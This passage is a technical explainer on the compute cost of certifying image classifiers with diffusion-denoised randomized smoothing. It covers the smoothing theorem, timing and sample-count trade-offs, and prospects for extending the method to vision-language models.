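# The compute cost of certifying image models with a denoiser, and whether it can extend to foundation models

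## How noise, a denoiser and a vote produce a guarantee

Denoised smoothing gives an image classifier a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to its input can alter its answer. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, cleans each copy with a denoiser (a neural network that removes noise), runs an ordinary pretrained classifier on the results and takes the most frequent answer. The classifier does not need retraining. But one guarantee can take ten thousand or more runs of a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and this is a large part of why the method has stayed mostly in research papers.

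### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual measure of "slightly" in this field is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares, take the root. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. For a sense of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 grey levels, or ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. A photograph from ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, has about 150,000 values at the usual resolution of 224 by 224. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by a third of one grey level. That is often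 enough to bring the accuracy of an undefended modern classifier close to zero, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. It helps against the attacks that people have tried. But when one attack fails on an image, a stronger one may still succeed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image up to a stated length, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

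### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing starts from any function f that takes an image and returns a class. This is the base classifier. From it one builds a second classifier g, the smoothed classifier, which returns whatever class f returns most often when every pixel value of the image carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Let p be the probability of that most frequent class. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every change to the image shorter than

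R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is the certified radius. (The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class. The short form assumes the worst, that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival.)

Suppose σ = 0.25 and f returns "dog" on 99% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 0.58. If "dog" came up on 90% of copies, the radius would be 0.32. At 60% it would be 0.06, and at 50% there would be no certificate.

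A vote under random noise limits what a deliberate attacker can do because changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by only δ. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97, while the attacker's change has a length of perhaps 0.5. The old and new clouds therefore overlap heavily, and a class with 99% of the votes can lose them only gradually as the change grows. The proof bounds how fast this can happen. Among all base classifiers with the same p, the one most favorable to the attacker has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In the example, that boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. A change of length 0.25 moves the image one standard deviation closer to it, and "dog" still keeps at least 91% of the votes. After a change of 0.5 it keeps at least 63%, and at 0.58 it may be down to half.

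The theorem holds for any f, including a very large network, a chain of several networks, or a function with its own randomness. This makes the method a candidate for large pretrained models. The bound is tight, meaning that if p is all one knows about f, no larger radius can be proved. A larger radius therefore needs a higher σ or a higher p, but raising σ tends to lower p because heavier noise makes images harder to recognise.

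### Prediction, certification and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by running f on many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting the class and another for certifying that the prediction is robust.

Prediction requires only the vote. The defender classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies of the image and returns the most common class if its lead over the runner-up passes a statistical test. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and returns no class. The test limits the chance of returning a class other than g's true answer, for instance to 0.1%. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% limit, prediction abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

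Certification takes far more copies than prediction because it must also produce a radius. A small batch picks the candidate class. The votes for that class in a fresh, much larger batch, 100,000 copies in the 2019 experiments, are used to calculate a cautious lower bound on p, which replaces p in the formula. If the bound does not exceed one half, certification abstains too. The failure probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001, is the chance that unlucky noise makes the stated radius too large. For their ImageNet classifier, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds.

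A service that only predicts still runs the smoothed classifier and gets whatever robustness that classifier has, but it doesn't compute the radius for each image. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who cannot change the winner may still be able to push the vote so close to a tie that prediction abstains. The theorem rules out a different answer from g within the radius, but it doesn't rule out an abstention.

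A defender sees only the image that arrived, but its certificate also covers the clean original if the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius. Suppose certification returns "dog" with a radius of 0.58 for an image x′. The smoothed classifier g then returns "dog" everywhere within 0.58 of x′. If an attacker made x′ by changing a clean photograph x by less than 0.58, then x lies within that distance, so g also returns "dog" for x and the attack did not change the answer. The answer can still be wrong, since g can misclassify clean photographs too. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size.

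### Why a pretrained classifier needs a denoiser

The theorem holds for every classifier f, but it gives no useful guarantee for most of them. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies lie near the original image, and at moderate noise levels they don't resemble the images in an ordinary training set. A classifier trained only on clean photographs gives inconsistent answers on these copies, which lowers p and shrinks the radius or eliminates it. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the base classifier on noisy images, and certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Their approach requires a model trained for the purpose, which a company with a large classifier already in service may not want to build and maintain.

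*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of an unmodified pretrained classifier. The theorem places no conditions on the base classifier, so the guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier together without a new proof. For an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a standard image network, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4% with no denoiser, 33% with a denoiser trained using the classifier's own gradients, and 31% with one trained on stand-in classifiers. The last result may be the more interesting one in practice because it needs no access to the inside of the model. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to the commercial image-recognition services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, and found that denoisers did better when the training rewarded not only reproducing the original pixels but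 also keeping the label that the classifier gives to the clean image.

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The attacker's change may well survive denoising, and the proof covers that case. Earlier defences relied on denoisers to remove the attacker's change, and attackers broke those defences. The certificate applies only to the whole smoothed pipeline, so the pretrained classifier is as fragile as before when run by itself.

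### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Even with its denoiser, the ResNet-50 stayed well behind the 49% of a network trained on noise. Carlini and colleagues overtook both in 2022 by taking a denoiser off the shelf. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many different strengths, which it indexes by a timestep t. At timestep t a training image x becomes

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

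where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and the network learns to estimate ε from x_t. The number α_t sets the mix: close to 1 the image is almost clean, close to 0 it is almost pure noise. It has no connection with the failure probability α, and the clash of symbols is just an accident of two literatures meeting. With such a model in hand, diffusion denoised smoothing goes as follows.

1. Draw Gaussian noise at level σ and add it to the image.
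2. Find the matching timestep. Multiplying the noisy image by √α_t leaves noise with variance α_t·σ², while the diffusion model expects 1 − α_t. Setting these equal gives σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so σ = 0.5 gives α_t = 0.8.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, which is about 0.89 in this case.
4. Run the diffusion model once to get a noise estimate ε̂, and solve for the clean image: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t)·ε̂)/√α_t.
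5. Run the pretrained classifier on x̂ and record the class.
6. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes, and predict or certify as before.

The σ in step 2's formula is on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and is twice as wide as the 0-to-1 scale used for the radii here. A noise level of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore gives α_t = 0.8, and a noise level of 0.5 gives α_t = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues correct for the difference at the other end of the calculation, by halving the radius. *Stimulating Diffusion Model for Image Denoising via Adaptive Embedding and Ensembling* (2023) applies the same factor of two in ordinary image denoising, converting noise of 50 grey levels to 2·50/255, about 0.39, for which the closest timestep is 115.

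Step 4 uses one-shot denoising, which stops the diffusion model after a single estimate. Generating a picture normally takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, with a little fresh noise added at each. Stopping early saves nearly all of that computation, and the classifier is usually more accurate on the result. One-shot images are blurry but mostly faithful to the original, whereas the full process adds crisp detail that the photograph never had, sometimes enough to turn it into a picture of something else. However, a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, beat one-shot denoising on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images. It raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0, but by less than four points at σ = 0.25. It also needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

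Training a diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels makes it a better denoiser, even though the defender uses only one level at a time. Carlini and colleagues trained denoisers on CIFAR-10 with narrower and wider ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained on that level alone, and 72.3% when the denoiser had trained on the full range.

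The denoiser leaves more error as the noise increases. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) substitute the noising formula into step 4 and get x̂ = x + σ·(ε − ε̂), so the remaining error is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by the noise level. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the denoised versions moved steadily further from the originals as σ rose, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of visual similarity.

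### The ImageNet results

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. They certified 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives their certified accuracy in percent, and the value at radius 0 is plain accuracy.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
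|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points better than any earlier certified defence. At radius 2.0 the best figure drops to 29.5%, and it comes from a different row of the table. No single smoothed classifier achieves both figures, because each uses one σ, chosen before deployment. The zeros appear because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius much above 0.8. At radius 3.0 the off-the-shelf pipeline did worse than purpose-built classifiers, the best of which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise the diffusion model produces features of the wrong class.

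Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reran the 2022 pipeline and got somewhat lower figures of 64.4% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0. They also show that the best noise level varies widely between images, and use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each one. This choice needs its own certificate because the proof requires σ to stay constant within the radius, and on CIFAR-10 this added about 60% to the running time. On ImageNet, with a classifier fine-tuned to match, the method gave 60.6% at radius 0.5 but only 17.0% at 2.0, so it eases the trade-off at middle radii but does worse at large ones.

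Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps more. Hedayatnia and colleagues train on the noise that misleads the classifier most, and report certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 40% at radius 2.0. Fine-tuning on randomly noised and denoised images gave 68% and 39% in the same test. The test used 100 ImageNet images, so the advantage at radius 2.0 is a single image.

A network can be certified without random noise if it is designed with a Lipschitz bound, a known limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. The radius is then computed from the gap between the top class and the others. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1, with a plain accuracy of 41.0%. The diffusion pipeline had certified 54.3% at that radius four years earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to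 LipNeXt, because BEiT had extra training data and LipNeXt's guarantee carries no failure probability. A Lipschitz design must be in place from the start of training, so sampling is the more realistic route for a large model that already exists.

### Zero-shot classifiers and vision-language models

The classifiers described so far choose from a list of classes fixed in training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no such list. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector. Such a model is called a zero-shot classifier because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Once the prompts are fixed,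 CLIP maps each image to a class like any other classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged when CLIP classifies denoised images.

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question, and writes text in reply. In a common design, an image encoder, often a CLIP-style one, turns the image into a series of vectors, a small network converts these into the form in which a language model receives words, and the language model generates the answer piece by piece. Chatbots that accept photographs commonly work this way. Smoothing such a model is harder than smoothing a classifier because the theorem relies on counting votes for classes, and free text has no classes. "A dog" and "a brown dog on a lawn" are different strings, and over 10,000 noisy copies of an image, a model might hardly ever write the same sentence twice. Someone therefore has to decide which answers count as the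 same before the votes can be counted.

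## Where the time goes in one certificate

Once a defender has counted the votes, the lower bound on p and the radius take almost no time to compute. Nearly all of the cost comes from running the networks, and it follows a short formula:

time = N × (b × t_d + t_c)

Here N is the number of noisy copies and b is the number of denoising steps per copy, which is 1 for one-shot denoising. One forward pass (a single run of a network on one input) takes t_d seconds for the denoiser and t_c seconds for the classifier. N runs into the thousands because certifying a large radius takes a lot of statistical evidence. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) similarly attributes most of the compute in ordinary smoothing to the number of noisy samples times the compute per forward pass.

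### Four hours or eight minutes

Carlini and colleagues give only one timing for their ImageNet pipeline with N = 10,000, a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 (a data-centre GPU released in 2020) at a batch size of 32. Batch size is the number of images the GPU processes together, so the 1.5 seconds could be the time for each noisy copy or for a batch of 32. If it is for each copy, a certificate takes 15,000 seconds, or about 4.2 hours. If it is for a batch, the 313 batches take about 470 seconds, or just under eight minutes.

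Later measurements support the second reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, timed the same denoiser at the same N on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU of the same generation as the A100. Denoising took 553 seconds and classification with a ResNet-50 took 11, or 56 milliseconds per copy in total. On the first reading, the A100 would have been about 27 times slower, and that gap is far too large for the bigger classifier to explain. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reran the 2022 pipeline with a smaller classifier on an A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Each certificate took 3 minutes 52 seconds.

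| Timing at N = 10,000 | GPU | Seconds per certificate | GPU-hours for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 1.5 s per copy | A100 | 15,000 | 4,167 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 1.5 s per batch | A100 | 469 | 130 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | RTX A6000 | 564 | 157 |
| Lei and colleagues, mid-sized classifier | A800 | 232 | 64 |

The last column is for one noise level. Carlini and colleagues tested three, so their ImageNet evaluation probably took around 390 GPU-hours. At the measured speeds, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set at one noise level would take between 3,200 and 7,800 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues call this overhead prohibitive and note that it has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. The small test sets also weaken the evidence. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage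 points, and several of the improvements described below are not much larger.

The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so a deployed service could finish a certificate in a few seconds by using a hundred GPUs. The bill wouldn't fall, because the total GPU-hours would stay the same. Prediction with 100 copies takes two to six seconds on one GPU at the measured speeds.

The more recent papers have not greatly reduced the computation in the basic pipeline. Hedayatnia and colleagues still used the 552-million-parameter denoiser in 2025, though with a classifier of only 87 million parameters. The 2025 and 2026 work covered here also ran on fairly old hardware. It used A100s, the A800 and RTX 4090s, which were all on sale by the end of 2022. A newer GPU would shorten every time in the table, but the number of forward passes would stay the same. Sun and colleagues train a model to choose the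 noise level for each image, and to create the training labels they first had to certify a full dataset at three noise levels. This was the most computationally demanding part of their training, and for ImageNet they spread it over 128 GPUs.

### The denoiser's share

Zhang and colleagues measured 564 seconds in total, of which the denoiser took 553 (98%). One pass through the denoiser took as long as 50 passes through the ResNet-50. The denoiser has far more parameters than the ResNet-50, and it does much of its work at high resolution because it has to produce a full-size image. A classifier can shrink the image early on because it only has to produce a label.

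The timings by Lei and colleagues point to a similar share. Their classifier had about 90 million parameters, and another network of that size took 6 seconds to process 10,000 noisy images on the same GPU. If the classifier was equally fast, the denoiser took about 226 of the 232 seconds, or 97%.

The denoiser's share of the time was probably lower in the original pipeline. Zhang and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues ran their classifier, BEiT, on 512 by 512 images, which have about five times as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224. Carlini and colleagues timed the two networks only together. If the denoiser needed 226 seconds on their A100 as well, up to half of the 469 seconds may have gone to BEiT. This is an upper estimate, because differences in software and batch size could also explain part of the gap. Still, the 98% figure applies to a pipeline with a small classifier and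 shouldn't be treated as a property of the method.

Each CIFAR-10 copy takes much less compute than an ImageNet copy because the images are small. Carlini and colleagues denoised the copies with a 50-million-parameter diffusion model and classified them with an 87-million-parameter model. Together, the two models processed 825 images per second on an A100, so a certificate with N = 100,000 took about two minutes. An ImageNet certificate took four times as long with a tenth as many copies, and would take 78 minutes at the same N. Even so, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at one noise level takes about 337 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller classifier and measured 97 seconds per CIFAR-10 certificate, 90 of them for denoising.

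A large N is practical when the networks are small. Lei and colleagues certified an ImageNet image in 80 seconds at N = 100,000 on the A800, using a classifier trained on noise, which needs no denoiser. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies models that output a number instead of a class, reports 5 to 10 seconds per certificate at N = 10,000 on an A100. Both take at most a millisecond per sample, compared with 23 to 56 milliseconds for the diffusion pipelines on ImageNet.

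### Refinements that multiply the bill

The simplest way to use more compute is to take more denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler that calls the denoiser 35 times per copy, which would increase the time for the CIFAR-10 certificate from 97 seconds to about 53 minutes. At σ = 1.0, the sampler greatly improved accuracy with a weaker classifier, but with their stronger one it raised accuracy on denoised images only from 50.8% to 54.0%.

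Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, combine several steps with a second vote. Their method sends each noisy copy through the diffusion model K times with different random seeds, using b steps each time. It then classifies all K results and counts the majority class as that copy's single vote. The formula becomes

time = N × K × (b × t_d + t_c)

The main experiments used K = 40 and b = 10, so each noisy copy needed 400 denoiser calls and an ImageNet certificate needed four million. Adding steps improved certified accuracy only with the second vote; otherwise it lowered accuracy, probably because each step adds fresh noise.

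DiffSmooth, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses its extra computation on the classifier. It denoises each copy once, makes m versions of the cleaned image with a little fresh noise on each, classifies them all and averages the classifier's confidence. A certificate therefore takes N × (t_d + m × t_c). Because a ResNet-50 pass is fast, raising m from 1 to 21 increased the time per certificate only from 564 to 776 seconds. On CIFAR-10, where the denoiser is small, the same change increased it from 97 to 240 seconds. However, the classifier must handle noisy images, so the method can't simply use an unmodified model. For the BEiT experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on noisy ImageNet images for 30 epochs.

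*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and lets the diffusion model build an image in 20 steps. At each step the model estimates the clean image, and the method pulls that estimate part of the way towards the actual input before adding noise again. Each pull reveals a little about the input, so it gives an attacker a little influence over the result. The method tracks this influence with differential privacy, a theory developed to limit how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. It stops pulling when the total influence reaches the amount that ordinary smoothing at noise level σ would allow, and the certified radius then follows from the usual formula. The model can run the remaining steps without guidance, either once or several times with a vote, or replace them with a single estimate of the clean image.

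The table shows the number of calls per noisy copy and the change in certified accuracy on ImageNet from the one-shot pipeline, in percentage points.

| Method | Denoiser calls | Classifier calls | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 1 | 1 | baseline |
| DensePure, 10 steps, 40 votes | 400 | 40 | +3.8 at radius 0.5, +7.2 at 1.0, +11.2 at 2.0 |
| DiffSmooth, m = 21, fine-tuned BEiT | 1 | 21 | +6.1 at radius 0.5, +8.9 at 1.0, +8.1 at 2.0 |
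| Adaptive, one-shot finish | at most 20 | 1 | at radius 0: −0.8 for σ = 1.0, +6.4 for 1.5, +4.4 for 2.0 |
| Adaptive, 5 votes | 20 to 100 | 5 | at radius 0: −1.6 for σ = 1.0, +8.4 for 1.5, +5.2 for 2.0 |

DensePure's gains are large but take a great deal of compute. Lei and colleagues timed a much lighter five-step version, which took 17 minutes per certificate with one vote and 52 minutes with five. The five-vote version took only 13.5 times as long as one-shot denoising despite making 25 times as many denoiser calls, possibly because the larger workload made better use of the GPU. By extrapolation, the full 400 calls would take between 14 and 25 hours per certificate on an A800. The ImageNet evaluation by Xiao and colleagues, with 500 images at three noise levels, would then take at least 21,000 GPU-hours.

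The lighter version also lost most of the benefit. With five votes, it certified 64.6% of images at radius 0.5, against 61.0% for one-shot denoising in the same test, but it did worse at radius 1.0 (38.4% against 41.4%) and at every larger radius. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off only at around 40 votes. They acknowledge that the method needs a lot of compute and suggest two steps and ten votes as a compromise, which still takes 20 denoiser calls per copy. In their own tests with two other ImageNet classifiers, this setting beat one-shot denoising.

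DiffSmooth appears to certify more images than the 2022 pipeline with much less computation, at least in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it. They also tested it with the total number of classifications held at 10,000, using 2,000 noisy copies and five classifications for each. The fine-tuned BEiT certified 75.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at radius 1.0, against 71.1% and 54.3% for the 2022 pipeline. Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as using the same amount of computation, but they understate the saving, because DiffSmooth ran the denoiser only a fifth as often. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, such a certificate would take about two minutes instead of nine.

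Lei and colleagues had less success with DiffSmooth. They fine-tuned a smaller classifier on noisy images and used 15 classifications per copy, which took 5 minutes 35 seconds. DiffSmooth scored 1.2 points higher than their one-shot pipeline at radius 0.5 and 2.0 points higher at radius 2.5, but 5.0 points lower at radius 1.0. The gain seems to depend heavily on the classifier and how it was trained.

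Shpilevskiy and colleagues raise a different objection, that DiffSmooth relies on stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing and is therefore risky against an attacker. This applies to Zhang and colleagues' theory of why the method works, which does make assumptions about the diffusion model and the data, but it doesn't appear to affect the certificate. The certification procedure treats the denoiser, the extra noise and the classifier as one randomized base classifier, which the smoothing theorem allows.

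The evidence for the adaptive method is more limited. It comes from 250 images, so the 4.4-point gain at σ = 2.0 amounts to 11 images. The comparison in the table also counts images that the method certified at any radius. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, the version with unguided steps and no vote lost much of its two-point lead over one-shot denoising at larger radii. With five votes, the adaptive method was about level with a five-vote DensePure. The version with a one-shot finish came within a point of that result without any inner vote. At the denoiser speed implied by the A800 measurements, 20 calls per copy would still take about 75 minutes per certificate. At σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in the 2022 experiments, plain one-shot denoising did best.

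### A very large model behind the denoiser

These trade-offs all assume that the classifier runs quickly, and they change when a much larger model takes its place. If that model needs 55 milliseconds per image, as the denoiser did on the RTX A6000, each takes half of the time. If it needs a full second, which is plausible for a model that writes an answer, a certificate with 10,000 copies takes 2.9 hours, and the denoiser accounts for 5% of that. A denoiser that took no time would then save nine minutes, while in the ResNet-50 pipeline it would cut the certificate from 564 seconds to 11.

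Extra denoising steps add proportionally less time when the classifier is a large model. Going from one step to ten would lengthen the 2.9-hour certificate by just under half, but would make the ResNet-50 certificate almost ten times as long. DiffSmooth's 21 classifications per copy would add 38% to the ResNet-50 time but multiply the large model's time by 20. DensePure at its full setting would take about a week per image, mostly because it calls the large model 40 times for every noisy copy. Methods that avoid the diffusion model therefore save the largest share of time when the classifier is small, while reducing N saves the same proportion with any model.

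## How many noise samples a certificate needs

A certificate needs a large number N of noisy copies because its radius depends on a cautious lower bound on the true vote share p, and more copies bring that bound closer to p.

### From a vote count to a radius

Cohen and colleagues use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog". The method rejects a candidate value of p as too low if it would produce at least 9,900 "dog" votes with probability α or less. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the smallest value not rejected, which here is 98.65% at α = 0.001. This gives a certified radius of 2.21σ, while a true p of exactly 99% would justify 2.33σ. Whatever the true p is, the bound exceeds it with probability at most α.

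The calculation is simplest when all N copies agree. A class with vote share p wins every vote with probability p^N, so the method rejects every p for which p^N is at most α. The bound is therefore α^(1/N), and the largest radius that N copies can certify is

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

This ceiling applies even to a classifier that never makes a mistake on noisy images. The table gives the certified radius at α = 0.001, in multiples of σ, for different vote counts.

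| Share of copies that agree | N = 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | no limit |
| 99% | 1.35 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 60% | none | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 adds 0.61σ when the vote is unanimous, but only 0.08σ at 99% and 0.03σ at 90% or 60%. Extra samples mainly buy large radii. They also get expensive quickly, because the share of votes that the class may lose shrinks with the tail of the normal distribution. With a unanimous vote, a radius of σ takes 40 copies, 2σ takes 301, 3σ about 5,100 and 4σ about 218,000. (Cohen and colleagues put the last figure at roughly 100,000.)

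The ceiling affects published results. The 2022 diffusion pipeline certified 13.1% of ImageNet images at radius 3.0, with σ = 1.0 and N = 10,000. Certifying an image at that radius requires at least 9,997 of the 10,000 noisy copies to agree. An image with a true vote share of 99.9% is robust to a radius of 3.09, but it loses ten votes on average, so it would be certified at radius 3.0 only about 1% of the time. With 100,000 copies, it would be certified about half the time. The 13.1% therefore partly reflects the number of samples and understates the smoothed classifier's robustness.

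Images with a vote near one half need many noisy copies for another reason. The defender has to tell a narrow majority from a tie, and halving the margin quadruples the number of copies needed. At a true share of 51%, the defender needs about 24,000 copies for an even chance of getting any certificate, and the radius cannot exceed 0.025σ, which seems too small to justify the computation.

Some of this difficulty comes from the short form of the theorem, which treats all the other classes as a single class. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) also bounds the runner-up's share and divides α between the two estimates. This raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 from 0.50 to 0.61, and it can certify images whose top class has less than half of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*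 (2025) similarly refines the estimate by partitioning the classes.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is also slightly too conservative, because a count of votes can take only N + 1 values. Voráček corrects this by adding a random number to the calculation, and proves that no other valid interval for such counts does better. The gain is largest for near-unanimous votes, but even a unanimous vote at N = 10,000 typically adds only about 0.03σ to the radius, so a better formula can help little at a fixed N.

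Raising p increases the certified radius much more than adding noisy copies does. In the table, moving from 90% to 99% agreement at N = 10,000 adds almost one σ to the radius, which no number of extra copies could do. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) raised p by averaging the outputs of 3 to 10 classifiers, and the average certified radius rose by 5% to 21% over the strongest single classifier. Averaging multiplies the classifier's compute, but the denoiser takes 98% of the time in the ResNet-50 pipeline, so running ten classifiers instead of one would increase certification time by less than a fifth.

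### Do 100 samples suffice?

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, argue that the usual sample sizes are wasteful. They derive a scaling law for the average radius over a dataset:

average radius with n copies ÷ average radius with unlimited copies ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z/√n

Here z depends only on the failure probability α and is about 3.29 at α = 0.001. The derivation replaces the Clopper-Pearson bound with the normal approximation p − z·√(p(1 − p)/n), puts this into the radius formula and divides by the true radius, which cancels the noise level. The relative loss is then z/√n times a factor that depends on p, and the law treats that factor as a constant.

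The 2024 version assumes that vote shares are spread evenly between some value above 0.8 and 1. If they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the constant becomes 2. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the even-spread assumption and requires only that nearly all images have a vote share above 0.7. It also tests the law on a vision-language model.

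The factor varies more than they suggest. Their formula gives 2.5 at p = 0.7, 1.7 at 0.8, 1.3 at 0.9, 1.6 at 0.99 and 2.8 at 0.999. So 1.64 is a reasonable average for a good classifier, but it can be far off for a single image, and extending the range down to 0.7 looks doubtful. The normal approximation also fails for very small n. The law predicts a radius of zero at about 29 copies, but the measured CIFAR-10 average at 25 copies was 22% to 24% of its value at 10,000.

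The law gives 1 − 1.64 · 3.29/10, or 0.46, for n = 100 and 0.95 for n = 10,000. Cutting the samples from 10,000 to 100 therefore leaves about 49% of the radius, and cutting them to 1,000 leaves 88%.

The measurements are close to this. In 2024, Seferis and colleagues tested the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. With 1,000 noisy copies, the average certified radius was 81% to 87% of its value with 10,000 copies on CIFAR-10, and 70% to 82% on ImageNet. With 100 copies, it was 51% to 55% on CIFAR-10 and 44% to 49% on ImageNet.

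Both papers describe these results too favorably. The 2024 abstract reports that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20%, but that figure fits only a tenfold cut. The 2025 abstract claims a cut of two to three orders of magnitude "with minimal loss", but losing half of the radius is not a minimal loss. Starting from 100,000 copies makes the loss only slightly worse, because the last tenfold increase adds so little on average.

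The average also doesn't show how the effect of using fewer copies depends on the radius. In the 2022 ImageNet results, the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, with σ = 0.25. That radius is 2σ, above the 1.5σ ceiling for 100 copies, so certified accuracy would fall to zero with 100 copies. At σ = 0.5 the same radius is 1σ and can still be certified, but 95 of the 100 copies would have to agree, whereas with 10,000 copies about 85% is enough. A hundred copies can be enough for a defender who wants a radius of about σ or less on images that are easy to classify. For a larger radius, the defender needs more copies or more noise, which makes the smoothed classifier less accurate.

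The 2024 paper suggests a more modest use of the law, profiling a classifier with 100 noisy copies per image and extrapolating to larger budgets. This seems sensible for deciding where to allocate compute, but the extrapolated radius is a forecast, and certifying it still requires drawing the samples.

### Spending samples where they matter

Using the same N for every image wastes copies on images that need few. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses N for each image in three steps.

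1. Classify a pilot batch, 1% of the maximum budget, and compute a rough range for p.
2. Look up the smallest N that keeps the radius within a chosen tolerance of what the full budget would give, for both ends of the range, and take the larger.
3. Draw the remaining copies and compute the radius from all the votes.

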